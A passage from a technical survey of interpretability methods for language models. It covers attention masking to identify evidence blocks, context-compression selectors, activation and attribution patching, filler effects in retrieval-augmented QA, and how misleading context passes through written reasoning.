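Allchin hides a block by subtracting 10,000 from every attention score that a position outside the block gives to a token inside it. He does this in every layer and from the start of the prompt, so no other token can pass on the block's information. All tokens keep their positions. To test whether a set of blocks is sufficient, he hides all the other blocks and leaves the query visible.

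On unique retrieval, hiding the needed block changed 98% of the correct answers, and hiding a random other block changed none. The random block is a weak sham control because it probably received little attention. Overwriting a record with filler is a better check because the record's positions can still receive attention. This gave the same result as the mask on all 200 retrieval examples compared.

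He combines the two kinds of test in what he calls the causal evidence set:

- If any single block is enough to preserve the answer, the set contains every block that is enough by itself.
- If no single block is enough, the set contains every block whose removal changes the answer.

A set of three blocks can contain three interchangeable copies or three steps that are all required. Because the set describes support for the correct answer, it will normally leave out a misleading record, however strongly that record pulls the model towards a mistake. To detect the harm, the experimenter has to hide the record and check whether accuracy improves.

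### Attention to records that the answer doesn't use

On the latest-write task, 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, depending on the model, were needed to cover 90% of the attention at the answer position, while the causal evidence set averaged 1.4 to 1.6 blocks. Each of the sets covering 90% of attention included an outdated record.

Sets that large would often contain an outdated record by chance, but not on every example. The three most-attended blocks still included one on 70–99% of examples. Even this is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one record was needed and other blocks had to fill the remaining two places.

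Evidence sets overlapped more between models than attention sets did. The Jaccard score for two sets of blocks is the number of blocks in both divided by the number in either. On the latest-write task, the score between pairs of models averaged 0.81 for evidence sets and 0.43 for the 90% attention sets. When Allchin limited attention to its top three blocks, the attention score rose to 0.76. Different models evidently attend to many of the same outdated records, so overlap in attention between models doesn't show that the text they attend to matters to the answer.

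### Training selectors on attention and on evidence

Allchin next trained two selectors with the same architecture and examples. One learned to predict which blocks the model attends to from the answer position. The other learned the known evidence, taken from the construction of the task and not from masking. Each selector kept 10% of the blocks, or four out of 32, and the mask hid the rest. These are the average accuracies:

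| Task | Everything visible | Attention-trained selector | Evidence-trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique retrieval | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Latest write | 97% | 93% | 93% |
| Unique retrieval, four times as many blocks | 32% | 62% | 73% |
| Latest write, four times as many blocks | 42% | 77% | 80% |

The outdated records did not hurt the attention-trained selector at the normal length, because it had four places to fill and could keep some of them along with the current record. Both selectors also did better than using the full context on unique retrieval, since hiding distractors removes their interference. The gain was largest in contexts longer than any the models had seen in training.

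Chains gave a very different result. Here the selectors kept three blocks, exactly enough for the chain. Allchin trained three selectors of each kind for every model:

| Model | Everything visible | Attention-trained selectors, average | Evidence-trained selectors, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 99% | 37% | 99% |
| Seed 1 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Seed 2 | 100% | 48% | 99% |
| Seed 4 | 98% | 93% | 99% |

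Individual attention-trained selectors ranged from 36% to 98%, and evidence-trained ones from 99% to 100%. All four models solved the task almost perfectly, so their own accuracy did not show that some selectors would do poorly. In the seed 0 model, the attention-trained selector always kept the first pointer and the final value but never the middle pointer, which that model had resolved at an earlier position.

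The training objective wasn't the cause. When Allchin swapped the two selectors' objectives, attention labels still gave 35–38% and evidence labels still gave 99% for the seed 0 model.

However, attention isn't always a poor guide to chains. When he trained a model on a harder version, with distractor chains and no fixed order for the records, the attention-trained selector reached 97%. Attention also worked, with 94–100% accuracy, when every query could choose its own blocks in every layer, as in ordinary sparse attention. But that approach keeps the whole context in memory, so it doesn't help shorten it. The failure comes from using attention at the answer position to choose one set of blocks for the whole run.

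### Following attention backwards

Following the attention weights back through earlier layers can recover the missing pointer. Allchin works backwards from the answer, multiplying the weights along each sequence of links and keeping the strongest path to each position. This resembles the best-route score in RIFT. The trace's three highest-ranked blocks gave 90–99% accuracy on chains, and selectors trained on the trace reached 98–99%.

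The trace also needs only one run of the model per example, whereas testing 32 blocks for both necessity and sufficiency takes 64 masked runs. For these chains, the masking experiments add very little to what a good reading of attention provides.

On the latest-write task, the trace did no better than attention at the answer position. Its top three blocks included an outdated record on 91–100% of examples. The models seem to retrieve every record with a matching key and select the current one afterwards, so a strong path can lead to a record that the model does not use. Masking can distinguish these records from the ones the answer depends on because it measures the effect on the answer.

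### When duplicates hide necessity and copying fakes sufficiency

Simple masking tests also go wrong when retrieved text repeats a record. Hiding one of several identical copies changes nothing, as with the two copies of the 4Kids passage, so ranking blocks by masking effect gives mostly noise. Agreement between models on these rankings fell from 0.25 with one copy of the record to 0.11 with four, while agreement on the evidence sets rose from 0.81 to 0.90.

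Testing blocks for sufficiency solves this problem but misjudges chains. Suppose that a prompt contains these sentences:

1. The Varn archive is in the same city as the Oster museum.
2. The Oster museum is in the same city as the Pell library.
3. The Pell library is in Lisbon.

The question asks where the Varn archive is. With only the third sentence visible, the model may well answer Lisbon, because that sentence names no other city. The sentence passes the test, although nobody could work out the answer from it.

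Allchin found this copying fallback in most of his chain examples. He added blocks in order of their masking effect until the model gave the right answer, then removed any that the model didn't need. The remaining set averaged 1.4–1.6 blocks. In 86–100% of examples, depending on the model, this set was only part of the three-block chain. Yet with the rest of the context in place, hiding a single chain block changed the answer 64–95% of the time.

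The copying fallback is a problem for the causal evidence set itself. Its definition looks first for a block that is sufficient alone, so a chain whose last record can be copied ends up with a set that contains only that record. To recover the evidence without being told the right blocks, Allchin therefore reversed the order of the tests:

1. Run the model with everything visible and record the log probability of the correct answer.
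2. Hide each block in turn and record how far the log probability falls.
3. Keep the blocks that lower it by at least 0.25 nats, up to the number that the selector is allowed to keep.
4. If no block passes, show each block alone and keep every one that preserves the answer.

A fall of 0.25 nats (units of natural logarithm) reduces a probability by about 22%, for example from 0.90 to 0.70. In a chain, hiding a block usually has an effect much larger than this threshold, so the method stops at step 3, before the copying fallback can give a wrong result. With duplicates, hiding any single block has too small an effect to reach the threshold, so the method continues to step 4, which finds the copies.

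On 8,000 examples, the combined method recovered exactly the known evidence in 87% of cases, and its answer contained a sufficient set in 92%. The table compares it with simpler methods. The last three columns give the accuracy of selectors trained on each method's labels:

| Method | Exact match | Contains a sufficient set | Chain | Unique retrieval | Latest write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency tested first | 49% | 59% | 75% | 97% | 92% |
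| Fixed number of blocks with the largest masking effects | 36% | 96% | 97% | 88% | 61% |
| Combined method | 87% | 92% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Gradients | 21% | 83% | 79% | 92% | 87% |

Selection fails on chains when it tests sufficiency first. Keeping a fixed number of blocks fails on the latest-write task because irrelevant blocks fill the unused places. Selectors trained on the known evidence scored 99%, 98% and 96% in the last three columns, so using evidence recovered by masking instead lowered scores only slightly, except on the latest-write task.

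The exact floor has a limited effect. Raising it to 4 nats lowered the rate of exact matches only to 75%. Allchin also rescaled the model's logits, which changes every log probability without changing any answer, and the rate of exact matches stayed between about 85% and 90%.

The combined method performs poorly when the two problems occur together. In another test, each context held two separate chains that led to the same answer. The method recovered a complete chain in at most 6.7% of examples, while attention did so in up to 27%. Hiding a block from one chain had little effect because the other still led to the answer, and when the method turned to single blocks, it found records that the model could copy. Retrieved documents could easily have this structure, with two sets of passages that each support the answer only when the passages in the set are combined. Using an invented answer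 that the model can't know from training wouldn't help, because the model copies the answer from the context.

### Outdated facts in pretrained models

Allchin repeated the tests on larger public models, using sentences such as "The code for NARO is 4821." In the version with conflicting facts, each context had 16 records, two of which gave outdated values for the code in the question. The model had to choose among several candidate answers.

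| Model | Correct answers | An outdated record gets more attention than the current one | Same, with no outdated record in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% | 29% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 45% | not reported |

The attention figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly. Hiding the current record changed all of those answers, while hiding a random record changed 0–1% of them in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi. The difference was smaller in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where hiding a random record changed 29% of the correct answers.

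These figures confirm that a model can give an outdated record more attention than the current one and still answer correctly. With two outdated records and one current one, random attention weights would give an outdated record the most attention two-thirds of the time. Yi is close to that rate and both Qwen models are below it, so the figures don't show a preference for outdated records. The Qwen models' attention somewhat favors the current record.

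The last column corrects for the attention sink, the excess attention that heads often put on the first tokens of a prompt. In the Qwen models, the answer position attended more to the first record than to any other on all 2,000 training examples. When Allchin placed another sentence in front, the first record usually lost this advantage, so it had received the extra attention because of its position rather than its content.

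This correction removed one of the study's main results. An attention-trained selector that could keep two of 32 records wasted one place on the first record, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on conflicting facts fell to 25%. Once he excluded the first record from training and selection, accuracy rose to 97%, matching the evidence-trained selector, so he no longer claims that evidence labels are better on this task. When it could keep only one of 16 records, the corrected attention-trained selector did worse than the evidence-trained one on Qwen2.5-3B (75% against 91%) but about as well on Qwen2.5-7B and Yi.

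The selectors still differed when only one record had the right key. With two of 32 records kept, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71% with the corrected attention-trained selector and 97% with the evidence-trained one, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 87% and 99%. Attention did worse in the task without outdated records, which is odd because those were supposed to be its weakness.

### How much the outdated records harm Gemma

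Gemma is the only model in the table that outdated records often misled. It answered 56% of the conflicting-fact questions correctly when all the records were visible, and at least 98% when the evidence-trained selector kept two records and hid the rest. Gemma already had the information it needed in the full set, but the records that the selector later hid were preventing it from using that information.

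The improvement came from hiding most of the outdated records, and it doesn't depend on evidence labels. In a test on 150 examples, the attention-trained selector also raised Gemma's accuracy, to 95%.

The size of the gain depends on what replaces the rejected records. When Allchin replaced them with invented records of the same length instead of masking them, Gemma scored 73% with the evidence-trained selector. It scored 100% when he kept only the current record among the invented ones, so the invented records alone can't have caused the errors. The selector's second choice may often have been an outdated record, which Gemma could ignore when nothing else was visible but not in a full context.

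### Two-step questions that defeat the selectors

Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi also correctly answered 81–95% of questions that required combining two records, where the record containing the answer did not mention the key named in the question. Keeping only the right two records preserved every correct answer. But when Allchin used attention at the answer position or the backward trace to choose two records, he got both right in at most a tenth of cases.

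Those methods pool the attention of many heads. He got much better results from a single head, which he picked for each model using separate examples. The two records that this head attended to most were the right pair in 65% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 39% for Qwen2.5-3B and 71% for Yi. Pooling had evidently hidden a useful signal, which fits the earlier findings that a few heads do most of the retrieval.

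On this task, the models were about as accurate with any of the trained selectors as with random selection, even though one selector had learned from 20,000 examples labeled with the right pair. The masking tests can therefore identify evidence that a selector can't learn to predict.

### Natural text

The evidence is less certain on ordinary text, because Allchin has to rely on human annotators to identify the passages that matter. He first used texts of 16 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with the answers replaced so that the model couldn't recall them from training. Hiding one sentence at a time found the annotated sentence in 92% of cases. With two sentences kept, a selector trained on these results reached 47% accuracy, compared with 35% for one trained on attention. Both were well below the model's 64% with the full text. Keeping only the annotated evidence raised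 accuracy to 77%, so the other sentences were lowering accuracy here too.

He then turned to QASPER, in which readers ask questions about research papers and annotators mark the paragraphs that contain the answers. The selector had to choose paragraphs without access to the question, so it needed to keep anything a reader might ask about. With a quarter of the tokens kept, the annotated paragraphs preserved 83% of the answers Qwen2.5-7B had got right from the full paper. Paragraphs chosen by their total attention preserved only 32%, slightly worse than the 38% for random paragraphs.

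A different use of attention did far better. *KVzip* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a compression method of the same name, which prompts the model to repeat the context and scores each stored key-value pair by the most attention it receives during the repetition. It then deletes the pairs with low scores, separately for each head. Allchin compared it with his own selectors on 238 questions:

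| Method | Answers preserved, 25% kept | Answers preserved, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| KVzip | 86% | 92% |
| KVzip scores used to choose whole paragraphs | 49% | 66% |
| Selector trained on masking results | 51% | 71% |
| Attention-trained selector | 34% | 55% |

KVzip was clearly the best of the four. Its advantage disappeared when its scores were used to choose whole paragraphs, so a large part of the advantage comes from keeping a few important tokens from throughout the paper. It also benefits from examining each new paper directly, while a trained selector has to generalize from other papers. However, KVzip needs additional computation, which *EchoPress* (2026) found takes 2.1 to 2.2 times as long as initially processing the context.

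KVzip also preserved every correct answer when a long log recorded both an outdated and a corrected value for one register, including in a harder version where the question could be about any register. Rules that use the question can do well too. SnapKV, which scores text by the attention it receives from the end of the prompt, preserved every answer about the corrected register.

These scores measure compression and are a poor guide to which paragraphs an answer needs. In the comparison with KVzip, the model read the entire paper before anything was deleted, so evidence could already have spread to the remaining text, as in Saha Roy's experiment. Testing whether the remaining text is sufficient requires masking the rest from the start. Allchin saw the effect of this spread in a task that follows a variable through several assignments. With 10% of the blocks kept, his evidence-trained selector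 preserved 85% of the answers when he masked the other blocks from the start, and 100% when he deleted them only after the model had read them.

### Counting

None of the selections Allchin tried worked for counting. With all 32 blocks visible, the small models gave the right count 87–93% of the time. He then kept the blocks that belonged to the family in the query, added others to reach 16, and hid the rest. Accuracy fell to chance, although every record that should affect the count was still visible.

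Hiding blocks that weren't part of the count disrupted it, possibly because this shifted the attention weights. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 32 blocks gives one-eighth of it to a family of four. If 16 of the other blocks are hidden, the same family receives a quarter, and a model that estimates the count from this share would answer eight instead of four. Allchin didn't test this explanation, but he found that masking blocks and overwriting them with filler gave different results on counting, although they had agreed on retrieval. An experimenter who hides retrieved passages may therefore change the answer to a question such as how many of them mention a drug's side effect, even when the hidden passages have nothing to do with the drug.

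## What counterfactual replay can and cannot show

Six studies show the main ways to alter a model's use of a passage and rerun the prompt. They change different things and measure different outcomes, so they support different conclusions:

| Study | Change | Kept the same | Outcome | Control | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Outputs of chosen heads and MLPs at the last position, copied from another prompt | Later components | Probability of the original answer | Removing random circuits | A few heads carry most of the direct effect when the model copies an answer from a passage |
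| Niu and colleagues | Chosen heads switched off together | Prompt and all other parameters | Distracting word's logit and the answer margin | Same heads off, no distracting text | These heads produce most of the repetition effect for one type of fact |
| *How LLMs Are Persuaded* | One head's output or attention, restored from a clean run | Persuasive prompt | Probability of the correct option | Every other head in turn | Where a passage flipped the answer, restoring one or two heads can undo much of the change |
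| Huynh and colleagues | Links to distractor images, cut in chosen layers | Prompt and token positions | Answers repaired and answers broken | Questions the model already got right | In one model, much of the distraction passes through the text after the images |
| Ren and colleagues | Which card the model can read | Prompt and number of visible blocks | Answer margin | Whitespace card of equal length, plus identity replay in a related test | A visible wrong label moves the margin, but the effect of sparsity is unresolved |
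| Allchin | One block hidden, or all but a few | Trained model and token positions | Whether the answer changes | Hiding a random block, or overwriting with filler | On simple retrieval, the answer depends on identifiable blocks unless the evidence repeats |

### Why the effect sizes can't be ranked

Restoring one head in Llama-3-8B raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47.3 percentage points on questions where a passage had already flipped the answer. Cutting links in Qwen2.5-VL corrected 47% of the errors that distractor images had caused. These figures can't be compared, because the first is a change in probability and the second is the share of wrong answers that became right.

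The size of a result also depends on which questions are counted. In Huynh and colleagues' study, the cut repaired 47% of the 2,323 errors, or about 12% of all 9,052 questions. After subtracting the correct answers that the cut made wrong, the net gain is about 10% of all questions.

The designs also differ, since Niu and colleagues tested whether a set of heads was necessary and the persuasion study tested whether restoring a single head was sufficient. Ranking the routes would require applying every intervention to the same model and prompts and measuring the same answer margin each time.

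### States the model never reaches by itself

An intervention can put a model into an internal state that no ordinary prompt produces. The answer may then change because the model has stopped working properly, and the experimenter may mistake the change for evidence about a route.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) describes how this mistake produced six false positives. In the main task, Qwen3.6-27B has to identify the language of a passage and look up that language's symbol in a table given in the prompt. Mazaheri copied internal vectors from a donor prompt that had a different table and a passage in another language. If the patch transfers the language, the model should look up the donor's language in the original prompt's table, which gives one specific wrong answer out of four candidates.

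If the patch breaks the model, the model may guess, giving the predicted answer 25% of the time. The unpatched model almost never gives that answer, so comparing the two runs would show an effect of about 25 percentage points even if the patch had transferred no information about the language. Mazaheri therefore compared the predicted answer with the average of the other two wrong answers, because a guessing model would choose all three equally often. By this measure, the effect first appeared at layer 36 of 64, where the model chose the predicted answer 11.3 percentage points more often than the average of the other two.

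This is a good reply to the worry about unnatural states. The predicted symbol doesn't appear in the donor prompt, so the model can produce it reliably only by combining the donor's language with the original table. General damage would be very unlikely to favor that symbol.

Another way to check for damage is to apply the same intervention to questions that shouldn't need the route. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports a test that stopped a selected set of heads from attending to an image. The probability of the correct answer fell by 0.112 on questions that needed the image, but barely changed on questions that came with an irrelevant photo and that the model could answer from the text alone. Blocking image attention in comparison sets of heads had almost no effect on either kind of question, although most of those sets were important for reading text. The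 100 heads that attended most to the image were no more important than other heads from the same layers.

Replacing a head's output with values from a real run is usually safer than replacing it with zeros, as the tests on entrainment heads suggested, but values that are normal individually can still form an abnormal combination. For example, if an experimenter restores one head's output from a clean run, later layers receive it together with outputs from other heads that have already processed the misleading passage.

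### Heads that compensate for a missing one

Other parts of the model may also respond to the intervention. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* mentions the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When an experimenter removes or changes one component, later components partly make up for it, as backup heads do.

Suppose the answer margin is −4, so the model clearly favors the gold answer, and one head contributes −3. If the experimenter removes that head and holds all later components at their original values, the margin rises to −1. But if the later components can respond, another head may add −2, and the margin rises only to −3. The removed head's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1. Both are correct, and the difference of 2 is the other head's compensation.

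The other head may already be active before the experimenter removes anything. Some heads reduce the probability of a word that earlier heads have copied, which researchers call copy suppression. If an experimenter removes the head that copies the word, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the probability falls by less than the copying head's contribution.

Basu and colleagues held later components fixed, so they measured direct effects. Niu and colleagues let the rest of the model respond, so their results include any compensation. Both approaches are valid, but a head with a small total effect may still have been active, and the model may still succeed without a head that has a large direct effect.

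The best check is to measure both effects and then remove suspected substitutes together. If removing two heads together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each one, they probably compensate for each other or work together. Restoring Qwen3-4B's two decision heads together also had a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one, but some of the extra effect may come from the shape of the probability scale, so measuring the effects on the answer margin would be more informative. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, too many to test routinely, so researchers usually have to choose a few groups.

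### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Some experiments replace only part of a vector, along a direction that seems to represent one piece of information. This can produce an effect that replacing the whole vector does not, even though it looks more precise. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such an effect an interpretability illusion.

A vector with two coordinates is enough to show the problem. The first coordinate is 1 when the prompt says Lisbon and −1 when it says Oslo, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but later components would respond strongly if it changed. The two vectors are:

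Lisbon: (1, 0)  Oslo: (−1, 0)

If the experimenter replaces the whole Lisbon vector with the Oslo vector, the answer doesn't change, because only the unread coordinate is different. Now suppose the experimenter patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch moves the Lisbon vector along v until its projection on v matches the Oslo vector's:

(1, 0) + (v · (−1, 0) − v · (1, 0)) v = (1, 0) − √2 v = (0, −1)

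The second coordinate is now −1, a value that neither prompt produced, and the answer may well change to Oslo. The patch used a difference that the model ignores to activate a pathway that the model wasn't using. The experimenter would probably conclude, wrongly, that v carries the city.

A simple check is to patch the whole vector too. If only the smaller patch works, the illusion is a likely explanation. The experimenter can also split the direction into a part that can affect later components and a part that can't, and patch each separately.

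The persuasion study does fairly well on these checks. Restoring only three dimensions of Llama's decision head worked about as well as restoring its whole output. Those dimensions came from the directions that varied most across real prompts and accounted for about 85% of that variation, so they are unlikely to be dormant. The test that added eight standard deviations of the routing feature is more doubtful, because values that large may activate pathways that ordinary passages don't use.

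### Gradient estimates that misrank heads

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive for a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of many components at once from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes. If a patch changes a component's activation from a to a + δ, and M is the answer margin or another output score, the true effect and the estimate are:

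true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)
estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate assumes the gradient stays the same throughout the change. This assumption can fail badly when a head switches its attention from one passage to another. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and the first has a score 5 higher than the second. The first token's attention weight is about 0.993. If a patch reverses the scores, the weight falls to about 0.007, a change of −0.987. But the weight barely responds to small score changes at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a change of only −0.066, which is about 15 times too small.

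*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, where the task was to predict which of two names completes a sentence. Researchers already knew that head 4.11 detects repeated names. It ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

Their correction adds a term for how the gradient changes along the path of the patch:

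corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. This moved head 4.11 up to 12th place. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
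|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction helped a lot with names and numbers but very little with factual recall, which is the closest of these tasks to answering a factual question. In Pythia-410M, one correction step raised the error on the names task from 22.3% to 47.5%, although five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

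Zhang and Wang also propose a score for identifying estimates that may be wrong, which compares the size of the correction with the original estimate. At their recommended threshold, the score flagged 89% of the components in Pythia-410M whose error was above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had an error that large. Researchers can therefore use the score to decide which components to check, but not as a substitute for checking them.

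Other studies disagree about how accurate the gradient estimates are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they were only weakly related to the results of real patching (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice the true effect. The estimate for head 4.11 was too small, however, so dividing all estimates by a constant wouldn't solve the problem. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attribution patching can miss important components but still did much better than the other fast methods tested. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and real patching in π0.5, a robot-control model.

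Attribution patching is therefore best used to choose candidates for real interventions. The main results of the six studies don't depend on it. Niu and colleagues used gradients to search for heads, but they then switched those heads off on held-out prompts, so an error in the search couldn't create the effect they measured.

### The choice of replacement text

Some experiments remove information by replacing it with other text, which can also affect the answer. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) found this in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, which studies systems where one model rewrites the retrieved passages before a second model answers from them. They wanted to know whether rewriting helps only because it makes the answer easier to find.

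To test this, they replaced the correct answer in the rewritten text with filler. If the second model still did better than with the original passages, the rewriting must have helped in some other way. The table shows the difference in F1 between the rewritten text with the answer replaced and the original passages, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Filler | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| The word "MASK" in brackets | −3.98 | +4.12 |
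| The word "REMOVED" in brackets | −8.85 | −4.31 |
| "the answer was removed" | −6.67 | −6.36 |
| "thing" | −9.07 | −7.81 |
| Three hash signs | −6.59 | −3.33 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, rewriting appeared to have a separate benefit of 4.12 points with the usual mask, but a loss of 3.33 to 7.81 points with the other four fillers. Perhaps the word "MASK" acts as a cue to fill in a blank, so the model does more to find the missing answer. On HotpotQA, the result was negative with all five fillers, so testing only that dataset wouldn't have revealed that the choice of filler can reverse the result.

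Li and colleagues handle this better in their main experiment, where they used the same mask to replace the answer in one condition and a random phrase of the same length in the other. Removing the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than removing the random phrase, across all 12 combinations of reader, dataset and rewriting method. Any effect the mask has in both conditions cancels out. An effect that depends on the surrounding words may not, but it would have to be very large to explain a difference of at least 28 points. Rerunning the model on unchanged text usually gave the same score, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference either.

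Ren and colleagues also compared tabs and spaces as filler, using eight SciFact questions and Qwen3-8B. The wrong label raised the answer margin by 0.093 with tabs and by 0.122 with spaces. They conclude that the choice of filler doesn't reverse the sign of their calibrated result, Delta, which is the difference between the sparse and dense effects. But this check doesn't measure Delta. The 0.029 gap between fillers is small compared with most of their Delta values, but it matters more for Qwen3 on SciFact, where one Delta is only 0.08.

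Attention masks avoid filler but have their own side effects, so a result is more convincing if it appears with both masking and overwriting. Allchin's result appeared with both on retrieval but not on counting.

### Weaker passages of the same length

Removing a distractor also shortens the prompt, so any improvement may come from the shorter length. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing distractors with other real passages. Each prompt had 20 passages of about 50 words each, and only the gold passage contained the answer. In the first version, a search system had ranked the other 19 as highly relevant to the question. The second version replaced 15 of those 19 with passages from much lower in the ranking.

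| Model | Gold passage alone | 19 strong competitors | 4 strong and 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

These figures count only answers that match the correct one exactly. With weaker passages, Phi-2 recovered 6.0 of the 28.0 points it had lost, and Qwen recovered 4.5 of 29.5. The confidence interval for Qwen's gain includes zero, but its gain was clearer, at 9.0 points, under a more lenient measure that accepts any response containing the correct answer.

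The recovery is better read as a minimum estimate of the harm from competition, because the second prompt still has four strong competitors and its 15 weaker passages may also be distracting. For the same reason, the rest of the loss should not be attributed to length alone. The black images that Huynh and colleagues used don't compete with the relevant image, so they come closer to isolating the effect of length, but they are much less natural than another photograph.

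The result depended on passage length. With 80-word passages, replacing the strong competitors did not increase Qwen's exact matches. However, strong competitors had lowered its accuracy only from 31.0% to 29.5% in that test, so there was little accuracy to recover.

This design separates the effect of competition from the effect of length, but it can't show which route the competing information takes. An experimenter could combine it with patching by copying a head's output from the run with weak competitors into the run with strong ones.

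### Changed answers and changed margins

An intervention can have the same effect on the margin in several prompts and change the answer in only one. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and an intervention lowers the margin by 3 each time:

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of gold answer | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | 27% → 88% | Yes |
| −4 | −7 | 98.2% → 99.9% | No |
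| +7 | +4 | 0.1% → 1.8% | No |

Counting changed answers would detect the intervention only in the first row, and averaging the probabilities would give that row almost all the weight. The third row resembles a real result, Qwen's on BBQ, where copying one head roughly halved the gap but changed few answers.

The number of changed answers therefore depends partly on how close the competing answers were initially. *MoGround* (2026) studied captions that distract a model from an image and found that the correct option's lead before the caption was added predicted which answers would change. By contrast, when Ren and colleagues inserted the wrong label in SCBench-KV prompts, the starting margin explained only 0.8% of the variation in how far Qwen3's margin moved. These results are compatible because the starting margin can determine whether a shift is large enough to change the answer without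 affecting the size of the shift.

Researchers sometimes measure a component's effect on an internal signal instead of on the answer, but a component can make information easier to read from the model's internal vectors without making the model use it much. Mazaheri measured how easily the language of a passage could be read from these vectors. Three components changed this measure by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

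The measured strength of a patch also depended on the scale. Mazaheri first ranked the language's name among all 248,320 tokens and expressed its position as a percentile, so rank 1 and rank 25 differed by only 0.0001. On this scale, a patch at layer 39 seemed only 1.1 to 2.7 times as strong as the best patch below the middle layers, and the difference wasn't statistically clear. On a logarithmic scale, which separates the top ranks, it was 25 to 38 times as strong.

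Users of the model usually care about whether its answer changes, but the margin is better for tracing influence. Experimenters should report both, because a tiny change in the margin can be statistically significant but have no practical importance.

### Deleting a route or replacing what it carries

Cutting a route tests whether the model needs it. Replacing the information on that route tests what the model takes from it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how different the two results can be. They trained small transformers to find a digit of a number in another base. Given the number N, the base B and the digit position D, the model has to calculate

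⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 in position 0. The models answered 99.8% of new questions correctly.

The researchers could predict N / Bᴰ very accurately from the internal vector at the token for D. When they blocked the answer positions from attending to that token in every layer, accuracy fell to 32.1%. Both results are consistent with the model calculating the value at that token and then sending it to the answer.

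They then left the route open but replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the token. Each replacement came from a prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs:

| Input that differed in the donor prompt | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.8% |

If the route carried N / Bᴰ, changing N or B should have changed the answer. Only changing D had any effect, so the route carries information about which digit to find to the answer positions, rather than the partly calculated result. Blocking the route had shown that the model needs it, but not why.

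If blocking attention to the sentence "The Varn archive is in Oslo" changes a model's answer, the blocked route may carry the name of the city, or it may help the model find the right part of the prompt. The first explanation is right if replacing the route's values with those from a prompt that says "Porto" instead changes the answer to Porto.

A route can be necessary even when a replacement has no effect. Donors with a different N changed nothing, although the model couldn't do the task reliably without the route. The donor has to differ in the information the route carries, so testing only one kind of donor can easily mislead.

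### Influence that passes through written reasoning

Most of these measurements use the probability of one token, usually the first token of the answer. This works when the model answers immediately. When it reasons first, the reasoning it writes may carry a misleading passage's influence to the answer even if the model never attends to the passage again.

Suppose an experimenter generates one reasoning text with a misleading passage in the prompt and one without it. They then put each text into both prompts and measure the probability of the wrong answer. These numbers are invented:

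| Reasoning text | Passage visible | Passage hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the passage | 80% | 65% |
| Written without the passage | 30% | 10% |

The passage raises the probability from 10% to 80%, a total effect of 70 points. If the experimenter keeps the original reasoning and hides the passage only at the end, the probability falls by just 15 points, to 65%. This measurement would miss most of the passage's effect, because the passage has already influenced the reasoning.

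In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) measured the influence carried by the reasoning. They added one misleading sentence to each medical question. The sentence either gave false clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. The assertion was more effective in all three models they tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model used for the next experiment, chose the wrong option 73% of the time with the assertion and 63% with the false evidence.

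The counterfactual replay used 40 cases, 20 of each kind, in which the model chose the wrong option but never mentioned the misleading sentence in its reasoning. At every fourth sentence of each reasoning text, the model received the same question without the misleading sentence, followed by the reasoning up to that point, and finished its answer 30 times. Because the new prompt didn't contain the misleading sentence, that sentence could affect the answer only through the transplanted reasoning.

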